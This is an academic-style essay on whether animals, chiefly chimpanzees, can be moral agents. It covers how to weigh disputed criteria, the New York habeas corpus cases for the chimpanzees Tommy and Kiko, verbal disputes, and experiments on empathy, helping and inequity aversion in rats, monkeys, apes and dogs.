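The wrong-origin reply differs from using a being's origin as evidence. If a parrot says "sorry" because its owner taught it the word, the teaching is a reason to doubt that the parrot regrets anything. Teaching is a simpler explanation than regret, and we could test it by checking whether the parrot says "sorry" at the right moments in new situations. The wrong-origin reply would exclude the parrot even if its regret were real.

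### How much one finding can change

Even when we disagree about the criteria for moral agency, we can reason about whether a particular being is a moral agent by combining our uncertainty about which criterion is correct with our uncertainty about whether the being meets each one.

Suppose that exactly one of three criteria is correct, and that meeting it is both necessary and sufficient for moral agency. We give each criterion a weight, which is our credence that it is the correct one, and estimate how likely a certain chimpanzee is to meet it. We then multiply each weight by the corresponding likelihood and add the three results to get our credence that the chimpanzee is a moral agent.

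| Criterion | Weight | Probability that the chimpanzee meets it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts out of concern for others | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Acts on the thought that it ought to | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Knows right from wrong | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

If experiments raised the probability that the chimpanzee acts out of concern from 0.5 to 0.99, our credence that it is a moral agent would rise only from 0.20 to about 0.35. Even certainty about its concern would leave our credence at about 0.35, because we would still think there is a 70 per cent chance that concern is not the correct criterion.

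Someone else might give the criteria weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Her credence that the chimpanzee is a moral agent starts at 0.33, and the same experiments raise it to about 0.62. She agrees with us about what the chimpanzee can do, but now thinks it is probably a moral agent, while we think it probably isn't.

The sceptic is therefore partly right. If she has good reasons for giving concern a weight of only 0.3, she can reasonably remain unconvinced by near-proof of it. But her credence should still rise from 0.20 to 0.35. She can call the experiments irrelevant and stay at 0.20 only if she gives concern no weight.

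The weight given to different views also affects estimates in practice. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers bases his estimates of how likely AI systems are to be conscious on mainstream views about consciousness, and that his own credences are higher because his views are more expansive. *Artificial Persons* (2026) claims that AI systems present a stronger prima facie case than any earlier candidate for having the capacities that, on one view, give humans a special dignity. That paper is about moral status, not moral agency, but its claim differs sharply from the view that the relevant attribute is implausible in digital systems, partly because the two concern different attributes.

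The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that evidence about one criterion has no bearing on the others. If finding that the chimpanzee acts out of concern also raised the probability that it knows right from wrong from 0.1 to 0.3, our credence would rise to about 0.41. The calculation also keeps the weights fixed, but we can learn many things about humans that should change them. If psychologists found that the people we praise for doing right seldom act on the thought that they ought to, we should probably give Korsgaard's criterion less weight. A discovery about humans could therefore change our view of the chimpanzee more than another experiment on the chimpanzee would.

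A being must meet every requirement for moral agency, so a sceptic who adds requirements can make it less likely to qualify. Suppose there are five independent requirements and the chimpanzee meets each with probability 0.8. The probability that it meets all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it probably isn't a moral agent even though it probably meets any given requirement. Pointing to a further requirement is therefore not necessarily a trick.

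The result depends heavily on the requirements being independent. Capacities such as foresight and self-control may well come together, and if they always did, the joint probability could be as high as 0.8. The result also depends on whether each requirement is really necessary. With four requirements, the probability is about 0.41. Adding a fifth that is certainly necessary lowers it to about 0.33, but if we are only 50 per cent sure the fifth is necessary, it falls only to about 0.37. A requirement that its proposer cannot defend should hardly lower it.

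### Telling a fair reply from an evasive one

Someone who disputes the criterion for moral agency may be right, just as a swimming teacher can reasonably say that a child who can float can't yet swim. We need some way to tell when such an objection is fair.

A requirement deserves more suspicion if it appears only after an animal has met all the earlier ones. Korsgaard's requirement is less suspect on this count because she takes it from Kant, who was writing in the 1780s, before the experiments on monkeys.

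But a late requirement can be genuine, because a new case may reveal a condition people had relied on without noticing. The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, gives the example of online friendship. Part of being online friends was that we would meet up if we were nearby, but nobody needed to say so until AI companions came along. We can check such claims against older cases. If a pen pal came to town and had no wish to meet us, we would have doubted the friendship long before AI companions existed, so the condition is not just an excuse for excluding AI. A sceptic who proposes a new requirement for moral agency should likewise be able to point to humans we already excused because they did not meet it.

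We should also ask whether the sceptic applies the requirement to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Kantian self-government is arguably beyond many ordinary adults. It also notes that we blame people who act from rage or habit and praise rescuers who act without thinking. A Kantian can reply that the rescuers have the capacity to reflect even if they did not use it. This is a good answer about the rescuers, but it does not cover adults whom we hold responsible even though they lack the capacity.

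A requirement for moral agency can be fair even if some humans don't meet it. Infants are not moral agents on any plausible criterion, and few people find that troubling. But requiring something of chimpanzees while excusing humans who lack it would be unfair.

A final question is whether anything could satisfy the requirement. Johnson's point about origins rules out every future computer in advance, however well it behaves. It may also rule out people, since children are products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions too. Some requirements are right to exclude a whole category. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because the right bank didn't issue it, but we can explain why the issuer matters for money. Anyone who thinks origin matters for moral agency needs to give a similar explanation.

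A requirement may also be possible to meet but very hard to check. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* acknowledges that there are no agreed, clear measures of consciousness. Moral agency may still require consciousness, but a sceptic who has no way to detect it cannot justifiably claim that a being lacks it.

### Whom the disagreement hurts

Disagreement over criteria undermines confident denial as well as confident attribution, because if nobody knows which criterion is correct, nobody knows that the chimpanzee fails it. Consider a sceptic who accepts that concern is nearly proven, along with the other probabilities in the example, but wants to keep her credence in the chimpanzee's moral agency below 0.10. If she divides the remaining weight between the other two criteria in the same proportions as before, she can give concern a weight of no more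 than about 0.03. She must then be about 97 per cent sure that the philosophers who favour that criterion are wrong, which is hard to reconcile with saying that the question is unsettled.

She might reply that denial only means declining to treat the chimpanzee as a moral agent, not that she thinks it is unlikely to be one. That is reasonable for punishment, but then the reason for the denial is the serious harm a false attribution would do, not the lack of an agreed criterion.

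Advocates can lower the bar until an animal clears it, just as sceptics can raise the bar once it does. Rowlands accuses Bekoff and Pierce of defining morality so broadly that it is no longer interesting to ask whether animals have it. Their definition, a suite of behaviours that regulate life in social groups, does sound very broad, but Fitzpatrick points out that they also require established norms, fairly advanced cognition and flexible behaviour, and that they count helping as moral only if the animal wants to help for the other's sake. These requirements would probably exclude an ant that rescues a trapped relative.

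The tests for sceptics also work for advocates, with small changes. We can ask whether the advocate proposed the criterion before seeing which animals would pass, whether she would hold responsible a human who met it but had no other relevant abilities, and whether anything could fail it. Floridi and Sanders's conditions do badly on the second test if we read them as conditions for responsibility, because they would make an email filter responsible for deleting a job offer. Advocates and sceptics should both settle their weights before an experiment, as far as they can. If someone raises the weight on concern from 0.3 to 0.6 after learning that chimpanzees are concerned for each other, most of the rise in her credence that they are moral agents comes from her change of mind about the criteria rather than from the evidence.

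One might also object that people attribute moral agency in ordinary life without agreed criteria. They blame a neighbour for stealing a bicycle based on what the neighbour did, without first resolving the disagreement between Korsgaard and Semler. If that is good enough for humans, it seems unfair to demand an agreed criterion before recognising other beings as moral agents.

This objection works against step 5 of the sceptic's argument, since it shows that the lack of an agreed criterion is not enough to justify denial. But the neighbour is an easier case than the chimpanzee. A typical adult probably meets all three criteria in the example. If she meets each with probability 0.95, our credence that she is a moral agent is 0.95 whatever weights we give the criteria, so we can ignore the disagreement. The disagreement matters for the chimpanzee because it is more likely to meet some criteria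 than others, so our credence depends on the weights.

If researchers raised the probability of meeting each criterion to 0.7, our credence would be 0.7 on any weighting. That is twice what near-certainty about concern alone would give us with the original weights. Advocates may therefore persuade more people with several moderately good experiments on different capacities than with one superb experiment on empathy.

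### Tommy and Kiko in the New York courts

In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American non-profit, asked a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus on behalf of Tommy, a captive chimpanzee in Gloversville. The writ allows a "person" to challenge an unlawful detention. The organisation submitted expert statements that chimpanzees are autonomous and self-aware. The court refused, and the organisation appealed.

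The appeal court did not dispute what the experts said about chimpanzee minds. Writing for the court in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Peters (2014) reasoned that society grants rights in exchange for responsibilities, and quoted a law professor's claim that rights are "connected to moral agency". The court concluded that Tommy, the chimpanzee in the case, was not a person for the purposes of the writ because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for what they do. Evidence of autonomy became irrelevant once the court also required the ability to bear duties.

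Some humans cannot bear duties either. Peters wrote in a footnote that this does not alter the analysis because humans "collectively" have a unique ability to bear legal responsibility.

The organisation tried again in 2015 and 2016, for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. According to its notes on the case, which are partisan, it had left duties out of its first set of statements because no court had ever required them for personhood. It now added about sixty pages from Jane Goodall and five other experts on chimpanzees, who claimed that chimpanzees keep promises, shun those who break social norms and have "a level of moral agency".

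A different branch of the appeal court rejected these petitions in 2017. Webber, in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on behalf of Tommy*, gave the procedural reason that they repeated earlier petitions and nothing relevant had changed. She also addressed the substance, writing that the abilities the experts described "do not translate" into an ability to bear legal duties. She had a point, since keeping a promise to another chimpanzee is very different from understanding a criminal charge, and the organisation did not suggest that a chimpanzee could be fit to stand trial.

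The organisation pointed out that infants and people in comas are not fit to stand trial either, yet they have legal rights. Webber answered that they are "still human beings, members of the human community". He therefore required a chimpanzee to be able to bear duties in order to have rights, but did not require this of humans.

Seventeen philosophers objected to this in a brief for New York's highest court, *Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant* (Andrews, Comstock and colleagues, 2018). They argued that the lower courts had used inconsistent conceptions of a person, and that any conception that includes all humans and excludes all other animals is arbitrary. The court declined to hear the case. Judge Fahey agreed with that outcome on procedural grounds, but wrote in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2018) that the earlier decision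 rested on "nothing more than" the premise that chimpanzees are not human. He noted that no one had rebutted the evidence about their abilities. He also thought the lower courts had used the wrong criterion, since a being can be a moral patient without being a moral agent.

The lower courts could argue that what matters is belonging to a kind whose members can typically bear duties. That criterion includes infants and excludes chimpanzees without applying different rules to them, and it is close to what Peters wrote about humans collectively. Andrews and colleagues reply that if the ability to bear duties is what matters, then that ability is morally relevant rather than species membership. They also ask why the relevant kind should be our species and not the great ape family, which includes chimpanzees. I think the second objection is easier to answer than they suggest, because a court concerned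 with duties could choose the group that shares a system of duties. The first is harder to answer, especially in the case of someone in a permanent coma who will never bear a duty again.

Even if the defence succeeds, it makes the evidence about Tommy irrelevant, because on this criterion he could not have become a person however responsible he was. But the 2014 decision referred to what chimpanzees cannot do, so the organisation collected sixty pages on their abilities.

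The requirement of duties in Tommy's case had some basis, since Peters cited a standard law dictionary that defined a person as a being capable of "rights and duties". The Nonhuman Rights Project later found that the dictionary's source had said rights *or* duties, and reports that the editors promised a correction. The courts did worse when applying the requirement to humans. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, the branch of the New York courts that had decided the 2017 case refused a writ for an elephant called Happy because, it said, its earlier decision had limited habeas corpus to human beings. The organisation had dismissed that part of the decision as a side remark, but the court called it a holding. No evidence about what elephants can do could have met a requirement to be human.

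## Whether the disagreement is about words, facts or values

The New York judges did not dispute what the experts said about chimpanzees, but still refused to call Tommy, a chimpanzee, a person. When people agree about what an animal can do but still argue about what to call it, they may disagree only about a word, in which case neither side has anything to prove. Fitzpatrick draws roughly this conclusion about the debate over whether animals have morality. If he is right, and if the point extends to moral agency, much of the dispute over the burden of proof is pointless.

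### Two projects under one name

Since researchers mostly agree about the animals and differ over the standard, Fitzpatrick asks what would make one standard correct. He takes the question from the philosopher Stephen Stich and his colleagues, who had asked it about research on humans. The psychologist Elliot Turiel held that people think moral rules are more serious than conventions and, unlike conventions, apply everywhere and do not depend on any authority. He also held that people justify moral rules by appeal to harm, rights and justice. Stich and his colleagues read this as an attempt to describe a natural kind, a category such as water that exists in nature whatever we believe about it.

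Whether moral judgment is a natural kind is an empirical question that depends on whether the features Turiel listed occur together. Stich and colleagues argued that they don't. In one of their studies, people were much more willing to accept an officer whipping a sailor three hundred years ago than today, although whipping hurts as much in both cases. Stich and colleagues suggested that psychologists might have to stop using "moral judgment" to name a distinct kind of judgment.

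Philosophers more often use conceptual analysis, in which they propose conditions for applying a concept and check them against intuitions about cases. Rowlands does this with a character he calls Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin feels for people who suffer and helps them, but he cannot examine his feelings or ask whether he should have them. Intuitively, he acts for moral reasons but deserves neither praise nor blame. Rowlands uses this intuition in his first argument for separating moral subjects from moral agents.

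Fitzpatrick thinks Korsgaard and Rowlands are analysing concepts, while de Waal, Bekoff and Pierce are looking for a natural kind, a set of capacities that evolved because they help animals live and cooperate in groups, so the two sides talk past each other. De Waal compared Korsgaard to someone who climbs to the top of a tower and declares the rest of the building irrelevant, and he added that "semantics are mostly a waste of time". But his lower floors are stages in evolution, while Korsgaard is asking what gives an obligation its authority over someone. She can accept his whole evolutionary history without changing her answer. Rowlands makes the reverse mistake when he complains that Bekoff and Pierce have given Kantians no reason to accept their picture of morality. Bekoff and Pierce were not trying to analyse what Kantians mean by "morality".

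The conceptual and factual questions partly overlap. Fitzpatrick accepts that Korsgaard would have to give up her view if psychologists showed that humans cannot govern themselves by thoughts about what they ought to do. He also complains that deciding first what makes moral claims binding, and then defining moral psychology to fit, "savours somewhat of stacking the deck".

### The core dispute and its labels

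Fitzpatrick argues that what he calls the core debate, among researchers who are looking for a natural kind, is largely terminological as it stands, although one might expect experiments to settle it. Bekoff and Pierce count sympathy, helping and the enforcement of rules as moral capacities. Albert Musschenga requires rules, though the animals need not be aware of them. Richard Joyce holds that a creature makes moral judgements only if it can think that a punishment is deserved, and Jesse Prinz ties such judgements to complex emotions such as guilt and shame.

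All of these writers could agree that chimpanzees feel sympathy, enforce some rules and have no concept of what anyone deserves. They would still disagree about which of these capacities to call moral, and Fitzpatrick cannot see what discovery would help them decide. By contrast, scientists who disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or the motion of molecules could find out by experiment.

Fitzpatrick thinks a better comparison is the old argument about whether vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls, have a language. Linguists may reserve the word for systems with a complex grammar or use it for animal signals too, but neither usage picks out what language really is. Joyce himself says that the only sensible answer about the monkeys is "In one sense yes and in one sense no", and that the same may be true of morality. He then calls his own sense of "moral judgment" strict and the broader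 sense loose. Fitzpatrick objects that this treats Joyce's sense as the more correct one without giving a reason.

In *Re-framing the debate over animal morality*, Fitzpatrick (2020) recommends asking about particular capacities. When rats help other rats, for example, researchers should stop asking whether the rats are moral and ask whether a rat helps because the other is distressed, and what role that distress plays in the helper's psychology. They can then ask whether laboratory rats are harmed by witnessing distress they cannot relieve. Researchers can make progress on these questions, and the answers bear directly on how laboratories should keep rats.

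This seems mostly right, but experiments can do slightly more than Fitzpatrick allows. A grouping of capacities is a natural kind only if its members share something that explains more than a list would, such as a mechanism or evolutionary function. If researchers found that sympathy and rule enforcement evolved separately for unrelated reasons, that would count against Bekoff and Pierce's grouping, much as the study of whipping counted against Turiel's. But several groupings would probably survive, and deciding which to call "morality" would still be a choice about a word.

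His conclusion is also limited to morality understood as a psychological kind. He sets aside the debate about what makes moral claims binding, but disputes about moral agency belong at least partly to that debate because moral agency involves responsibility.

### Banning the term "moral agent"

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts from a story told by William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them, and some people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Once everyone sees this, they have nothing left to argue about. As a first approximation, Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

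His test is to ban the disputed word. The parties then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not merely verbal; otherwise, it probably was.

We can try this on a killing that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes from the writer Carl Safina. Duane, a wild chimpanzee and former alpha male, tried to get a female called Lola to go away with him. She misunderstood what he wanted and did not follow. After several attempts he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. Suppose an advocate says that Duane is a moral agent and a sceptic says that he isn't, and we then forbid both to use the term.

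They might begin with what Duane could do. Both accept, as the Stanford entry does, that chimpanzees can inhibit their impulses and foresee many of the effects of their actions. Both doubt that Duane could ask himself whether his anger justified hurting Lola. If the sceptic claimed that a chimpanzee in such a rage cannot stop, they would disagree about a fact, and they could look for cases in which an enraged male broke off an attack because a rival appeared. But she doesn't claim this, so their dispute so far looks verbal, like the one about the squirrel.

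The advocate then says that Duane showed ill will towards Lola and that her companions would be right to resent him for it. The sceptic answers that resentment is appropriate only towards someone who could have recognised a reason to stop. Perhaps they are now disagreeing about the word "resent", as they did about "moral agent", so we ban that too. Suppose Duane lives in a sanctuary, where the keepers have moved him to his own enclosure, and he is now too frail to hurt anyone. The sceptic says that he should rejoin the group today, because the danger was the only reason for separating him. The advocate thinks that what he did to Lola is still some reason to keep him apart. They agree about his abilities and no longer use the disputed words, but they still disagree about what the keepers should do.

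Few real advocates would go that far. The Stanford entry describes philosophers who think an animal like Duane may be open to moral appraisal even though humans have good reasons not to punish him. Such an advocate might send Duane back to the group as quickly as the sceptic would. If all she means by calling him a moral agent is that he acted from a bad motive, the sceptic can agree, because Rowlands's moral subjects can have bad motives without being to blame. This second dispute is then verbal, although it began with the same sentence as the first. Chalmers says that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who the parties are and what else they agree about, so "Is Duane a moral agent?" can be a verbal question for some parties and a substantive one for others.

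The test may also not work for basic terms. If the sceptic and the advocate disagree about whether Duane deserves to be alone, and we ban "deserves", they may have no simpler way to state their disagreement. Chalmers allows for this and suggests that the moral "ought" may be such a basic term, so a failure to rephrase a dispute does not prove that it was verbal. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed statement, also fail to cover some merely verbal disputes in philosophy.

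### Who may be blamed, punished or asked to answer

The remaining question in the first dispute about Duane was how others may respond to him. Defenders of the concept of moral agency can say that the purpose of the concept was always to settle this question. We want to know whether a being is a moral agent because we want to know whether we may blame it, punish it or ask it to answer for what it did, and we cannot learn that from a complete list of its capacities.

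Fitzpatrick discusses a related objection, that if we stop asking whether animals have morality, we lose something that matters for how we should treat them. He quotes the philosopher Tibor Machan, who says that humans are more important than other beings because human life "involves moral tasks". Fitzpatrick replies that the word "moral" adds nothing to the argument, and that Machan has to say which capacity he means, which species have it, and why having it would make anyone more important.

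This is good advice, and it makes Machan's argument easier to assess. But explaining why the capacity matters requires a value judgment. In Duane's case, someone has to defend a principle such as "only a being that can ask whether it ought to do something may suffer a penalty for doing it". We can learn from studies of chimpanzees whether Duane can ask this, but not whether to accept the principle.

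The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes of this kind are genuine even though nobody can end them. He imagined teams that each play a game in their own style and compete to be called the champions. The title goes to the side that plays best, not the side with the most points, so each team's supporters keep arguing for their own idea of good play. Gallie thought that concepts such as art and democracy were similar. Each names a complex achievement that people value. People weigh its parts differently and know that others do too, but they all claim to follow the same original examples.

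"Moral agent" fits this description only in part. The concept is complex, and everyone starts from the same example, the ordinary adult human. But being a moral agent is not an achievement in Gallie's sense, since a murderer is as much a moral agent as a saint. People value the standing that goes with it, which includes having others take one's promises and accusations seriously. If the concept is contested in something like Gallie's way, a sceptic who refuses to consider evidence until everyone agrees on a criterion may be setting a condition that nobody will ever meet. This gives the advocate only limited support, because a long dispute does not make all the positions in it equally good, and someone who calls a thermostat a moral agent still has a weak case.

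In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell explain how people can mean different things by a word and still disagree. One of their examples, from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. One speaker may use "athlete" only for humans, while the other uses it for any animal that excels at a sport, so each says something true in her own sense of the word. They may still disagree about how to use it, and this can matter because we give athletes a kind of admiration and honour that we don't give fast animals. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation, and they think people can take part in one without realising it.

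If the sceptic and the advocate tried to avoid the negotiation by adopting two new terms, they would not settle the dispute about the keepers. They could call a being that acts from good or ill will an "A-agent" and one that can ask whether it ought to act a "B-agent", and they would then agree that Duane is an A-agent and not a B-agent. But they would still have to decide whether being an A-agent is enough to make a penalty fair.

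Korsgaard would probably deny that she is negotiating over a word. She thinks she is explaining where obligation comes from, and that there is a right answer. If she is right, settling the dispute requires philosophical argument about obligation, and if Plunkett and Sundell are right, it requires reasons to use the word one way instead of another. On either account, more observations of chimpanzees would not be enough to settle the dispute.

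### Reasons to keep the general question

The Stanford entry cites Rowlands, and Monsó and Andrews, as philosophers who still find the general question about animals useful because asking it helps us work out what a moral creature is. Rowlands's own work is some evidence for this. He arrived at the category of moral subjects by asking whether animals could act morally, then applied the same distinction to humans, including two ten-year-old boys who murdered a toddler in 1993. A researcher who studied only particular capacities, such as emotional contagion or self-control, might never have asked whether a being could act for a moral reason without being responsible for the act.

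In *Animal Moral Psychologies*, Monsó and Andrews take an approach closer to Fitzpatrick's. They set aside the nature of morality and review the evidence that animals have capacities for care, autonomy and following norms, though they hope that understanding these capacities better will also help us understand what moral practice is. They also show that some proposed criteria can be better than others. The abilities Ayala requires, such as foreseeing the effects of one's actions and choosing between alternatives, are as relevant to buying a house as to saving a drowning child. This is a reason, independent of any preference about words, to doubt that these abilities are enough to make anyone a moral agent.

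The general question can also affect what researchers look for. In *Tactful animals*, Monsó and Wrage argue that scientists have paid too little attention to how animals touch one another because they have worked with a narrow view of morality. Fitzpatrick also thinks that fixed ideas about morality have led researchers to study some capacities more than others, but he concludes that they should stop organising their work around the word. Both recommendations are reasonable for different purposes. A biologist planning an experiment on rats loses little by dropping the word "moral", but someone who has to decide whether blame is ever appropriate for an animal must still ask what makes blame appropriate, whatever words she uses.

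### Where each diagnosis puts the burden

If two people disagree only about a word, neither bears a burden of proof. Each should say how she is using the word and use it consistently. Suppose a sceptic agrees with her opponent about everything chimpanzees can do, but insists on calling them "proto-moral" until somebody proves that they are moral. She is asking for proof of a label, and there is no special reason to treat the narrower label as the default.

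If they disagree about a fact, such as whether Duane could have stopped himself, each side has an equal burden to provide evidence.

If they disagree about how to treat Duane, they owe each other reasons of a different kind. The advocate who wants to isolate him has to explain why it is acceptable to make a being with his abilities suffer for what he did, and her reasons need to be strong because isolation is hard on a chimpanzee. Someone who says nobody may even ask TJ, Semler's extraterrestrial, to explain a fire needs reasons too, though the stakes are lower. Behdadi and Munthe would begin with such questions rather than first trying to settle what moral agency is.

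Many disputes combine all three. In Tommy's case, the judges and the Nonhuman Rights Project disagreed about what "person" meant in law and about whether a being that cannot bear duties may have a right to liberty. The organisation's expert statements were evidence about a chimpanzee's abilities, but they could not show that those abilities were enough for a right to liberty. The judges who said the abilities were not enough also needed to justify that view.

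## Animal evidence and how it has been answered

Critics of the best-known experiments on animal morality dispute whether the behaviour counts as moral, and they have also offered rival explanations for what the animals did. Researchers have since tested several of these explanations, with mixed results for those who consider the behaviour moral.

### Monkeys that went hungry

In 1964 Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris, of Northwestern University, let rhesus monkeys operate a device that fed them but gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Simoneau-Gilbert reports that most of the monkeys held back from using it, and that two refused to eat, one for five days and the other for twelve.

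The main rival explanation is that the monkeys found the sight of a monkey in pain more unpleasant than hunger. The experimenters noticed that monkeys who had been shocked themselves were more likely to hold back, but this could be because they better understood what the other monkey was going through or because the signs of a shock frightened them more.

Later researchers have mostly studied gifts of food instead of shocks. In *Impact of internal and external factors on prosocial choices in rhesus macaques*, high-ranking monkeys were more likely than low-ranking ones to choose an option that also rewarded a partner. Monkeys almost never chose this option when an object replaced the partner, and they chose it less often when it left them worse off. When only one monkey could be rewarded, they always chose themselves. The researchers concluded that rhesus macaques help only when both sides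 gain.

This does not refute the 1964 result, since declining to give someone a treat is very different from hurting him. Many people who give nothing to charity would go hungry rather than electrocute a stranger. But it weakens the explanation that the monkeys went hungry out of a general concern for the welfare of others. The remaining explanation is a strong reaction to visible pain, which could be sympathy or revulsion.

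### Rats that open doors

In a 1962 experiment, psychologists hung a rat in a harness and let a second rat lower it by pressing a bar. They defined altruism as behaviour that relieves another animal's distress. Under that definition, a rat that pressed the bar only to stop the other's squealing would also count as altruistic.

*Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review of work on helping in rodents, describes a 2011 experiment in which Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues shut a rat in a small restrainer and let its cagemate roam around it. The free rat could release the trapped one by tipping the door over or pushing it up, but had not been trained to do so. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of the 30 free rats learned to open the door, taking about a week on average. Only 5 of 40 control rats did so when the restrainer was empty or held a toy rat.

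The researchers also offered some rats a second restrainer containing five chocolate chips. These rats opened both doors about equally quickly and left an average of one and a half chips for the cagemate. Rats with no trapped cagemate ate nearly all the chocolate.

The free rats may have opened the door to stop the trapped rats' alarm calls. The researchers thought this unlikely because only 13 per cent of their sound recordings from these sessions contained such calls. But the calls were more common in the first three days, before most rats had learned to open the door, so the noise may have played some part in the learning.

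The rats may instead have opened the door because they wanted company. To test this, the researchers changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate over about four weeks, but stopped opening it when the restrainer was empty. This is good evidence against the company explanation, though not conclusive. All nine had already spent twelve days in the original set-up, where opening the door did bring company, and the sight of a trapped cagemate may have kept prompting them to do what they had learned there.

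Sato and colleagues (2015) used water instead of a restrainer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes their experiments, a rat could open a door to let a distressed companion out of a pool. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned to do this faster, and rats that could choose between the companion and food tended to free the companion first. The rats did not open the door when the companion was dry and calm, which counts against the view that they only wanted company.

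The claim about sharing has less support. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, gave rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and thirty seconds with a familiar rat, while varying the amount of food and how hungry the rats were. The rats worked for both rewards, but the researchers did not find the altruistic sharing that the chocolate experiment had suggested. Since rats will work for company alone, it seems likely that company partly motivated the rats in the 2011 experiment.

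None of these experiments shows whose distress the rats were trying to end. Bartal's team accepted that a free rat might be relieving its own distress or the trapped rat's. The free rats spent more time near the restrainer than rats in the control conditions, whereas a rat that merely found the situation unpleasant might have kept to the far wall. But the free rats could not leave the arena, so they could not choose between helping and escaping. An experiment that gave them a comfortable way out would be more informative.

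De Waal treats the helper's own distress as compatible with empathy. In *National Geographic's Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, he suggests that old neural circuits let mammals "make the situation of others their own to some degree". On this view, a rat that is upset because its companion is upset is showing empathy, much as a man does when he can't bear to watch a child struggling in a river. This seems right about how empathy feels, but it leaves open whether the rat would be just as content to walk away, and we would think less of the man's rescue if that were true of him.

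### Capuchins and cucumber

In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys object to getting less than a partner for the same work. They had taught the monkeys to trade small rocks for food. The main experiment used only five monkeys, all of them female because males had not objected to unequal treatment in a preliminary trial. According to Science News' *Unfair Trade*, monkeys normally completed the trade about 95 per cent of the time, but a monkey offered cucumber after seeing another receive a grape refused in about 40 per cent of trials, sometimes by throwing the cucumber.

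The psychologist Clive Wynne objected in 2004 that the monkeys' behaviour counted against this interpretation. As Fletcher (2008) explains, the monkeys refused cucumber on 43 per cent of trials when a partner got a grape, but they were just as likely to refuse it when they could see a grape and no partner received it. If that is right, they may have refused the cucumber because they could see something better. Other researchers still count the 2003 experiment among those that found an effect of the partner beyond that of the grape, so even the original data are in dispute.

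In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (2017), Engelmann, Clift and colleagues proposed instead that a chimpanzee may refuse poor food because the human could have given it something better and chose not to. To test this, they had either a person or a machine hand out the food, with or without a partner present. The nine chimpanzees refused food more often from the person than from the machine, and the partner's presence made no difference.

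A German team later ran a similar experiment with twelve long-tailed macaques, who pulled a lever for their food. According to Technology Networks' *How Did Humans Evolve Their Sense of Fairness*, the monkeys almost never refused food from a machine but refused food from a person more than 20 per cent of the time. If seeing better food were enough to make them refuse worse food, they should have refused it from the machine too. The researchers concluded that disappointment with the person, together with some competition over food, best explained the refusals.

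For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues then requested the original data from 30 publications and obtained them for 23, covering 18 species and 60,430 observations. They coded each trial by whether a partner got a better deal and whether better food was displayed. If animals object to inequity, they should refuse food more often when a partner gets a better deal than when the experimenter only displays better food. They found no evidence of inequity aversion in these tasks, whether they analysed all the species, those for which earlier researchers had reported it, or chimpanzees and capuchins alone.

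This is much stronger than an ordinary negative result, because the pooled data should reveal an effect that studies of five or ten animals would miss. But the 60,430 observations come from far fewer animals, and the analysis covers only tasks in which an animal accepts or refuses an offer. It leaves out most of the research on dogs, for instance. The claim to have found no evidence of inequity aversion is also more modest than the claim that animals don't have it.

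Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, reported two studies in which bonobos more often refused to take part when they were worse off than a partner. Social disappointment did not explain the effect, but inequity only partly explained the second study's results. According to the Max Planck Society's *Bonobos react negatively to inequity*, the bonobos tolerated inequality more when the partner was a close companion. An earlier study in Ritov's data had tested five bonobos and found no such effect. Schweinfurth and Call (2021), in *Inequity aversion in capuchins*, had already found that capuchins' responses varied with the task and with how the monkeys were fed outside the experiment, so it would be wise to wait for another laboratory to repeat the bonobo result.

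Explaining the behavior as disappointment attributes quite a lot to a chimpanzee, although this is usually presented as the deflationary explanation. An animal that resents poor food from a person but not from a machine seems to expect something of people. The Stanford entry notes that such an animal may have social expectations about how others treat it even if it never compares itself with a partner. Simoneau-Gilbert argues that animals' expectations about how others ought to treat them help to explain how they hold each other responsible. On her account, disappointment might therefore matter more than a preference for equality, but only if it reflects more than being used to getting good food from people.

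### The guilty look

In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested fourteen dogs and their owners to see whether dogs look guilty because they have disobeyed or because their owners scold them. Each owner forbade the dog to eat a treat and then left the room. Some of the time, the dog ate the treat. Horowitz then told the owner whether the dog had obeyed, sometimes falsely, and owners scolded the dogs they believed had disobeyed.

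The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't, but they did look guiltier when their owners scolded them, especially if they had done nothing wrong. In 2015 Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues tested dogs without any scolding. Owners had to judge from their dogs' greetings whether the dogs had eaten forbidden food, and they did no better than chance.

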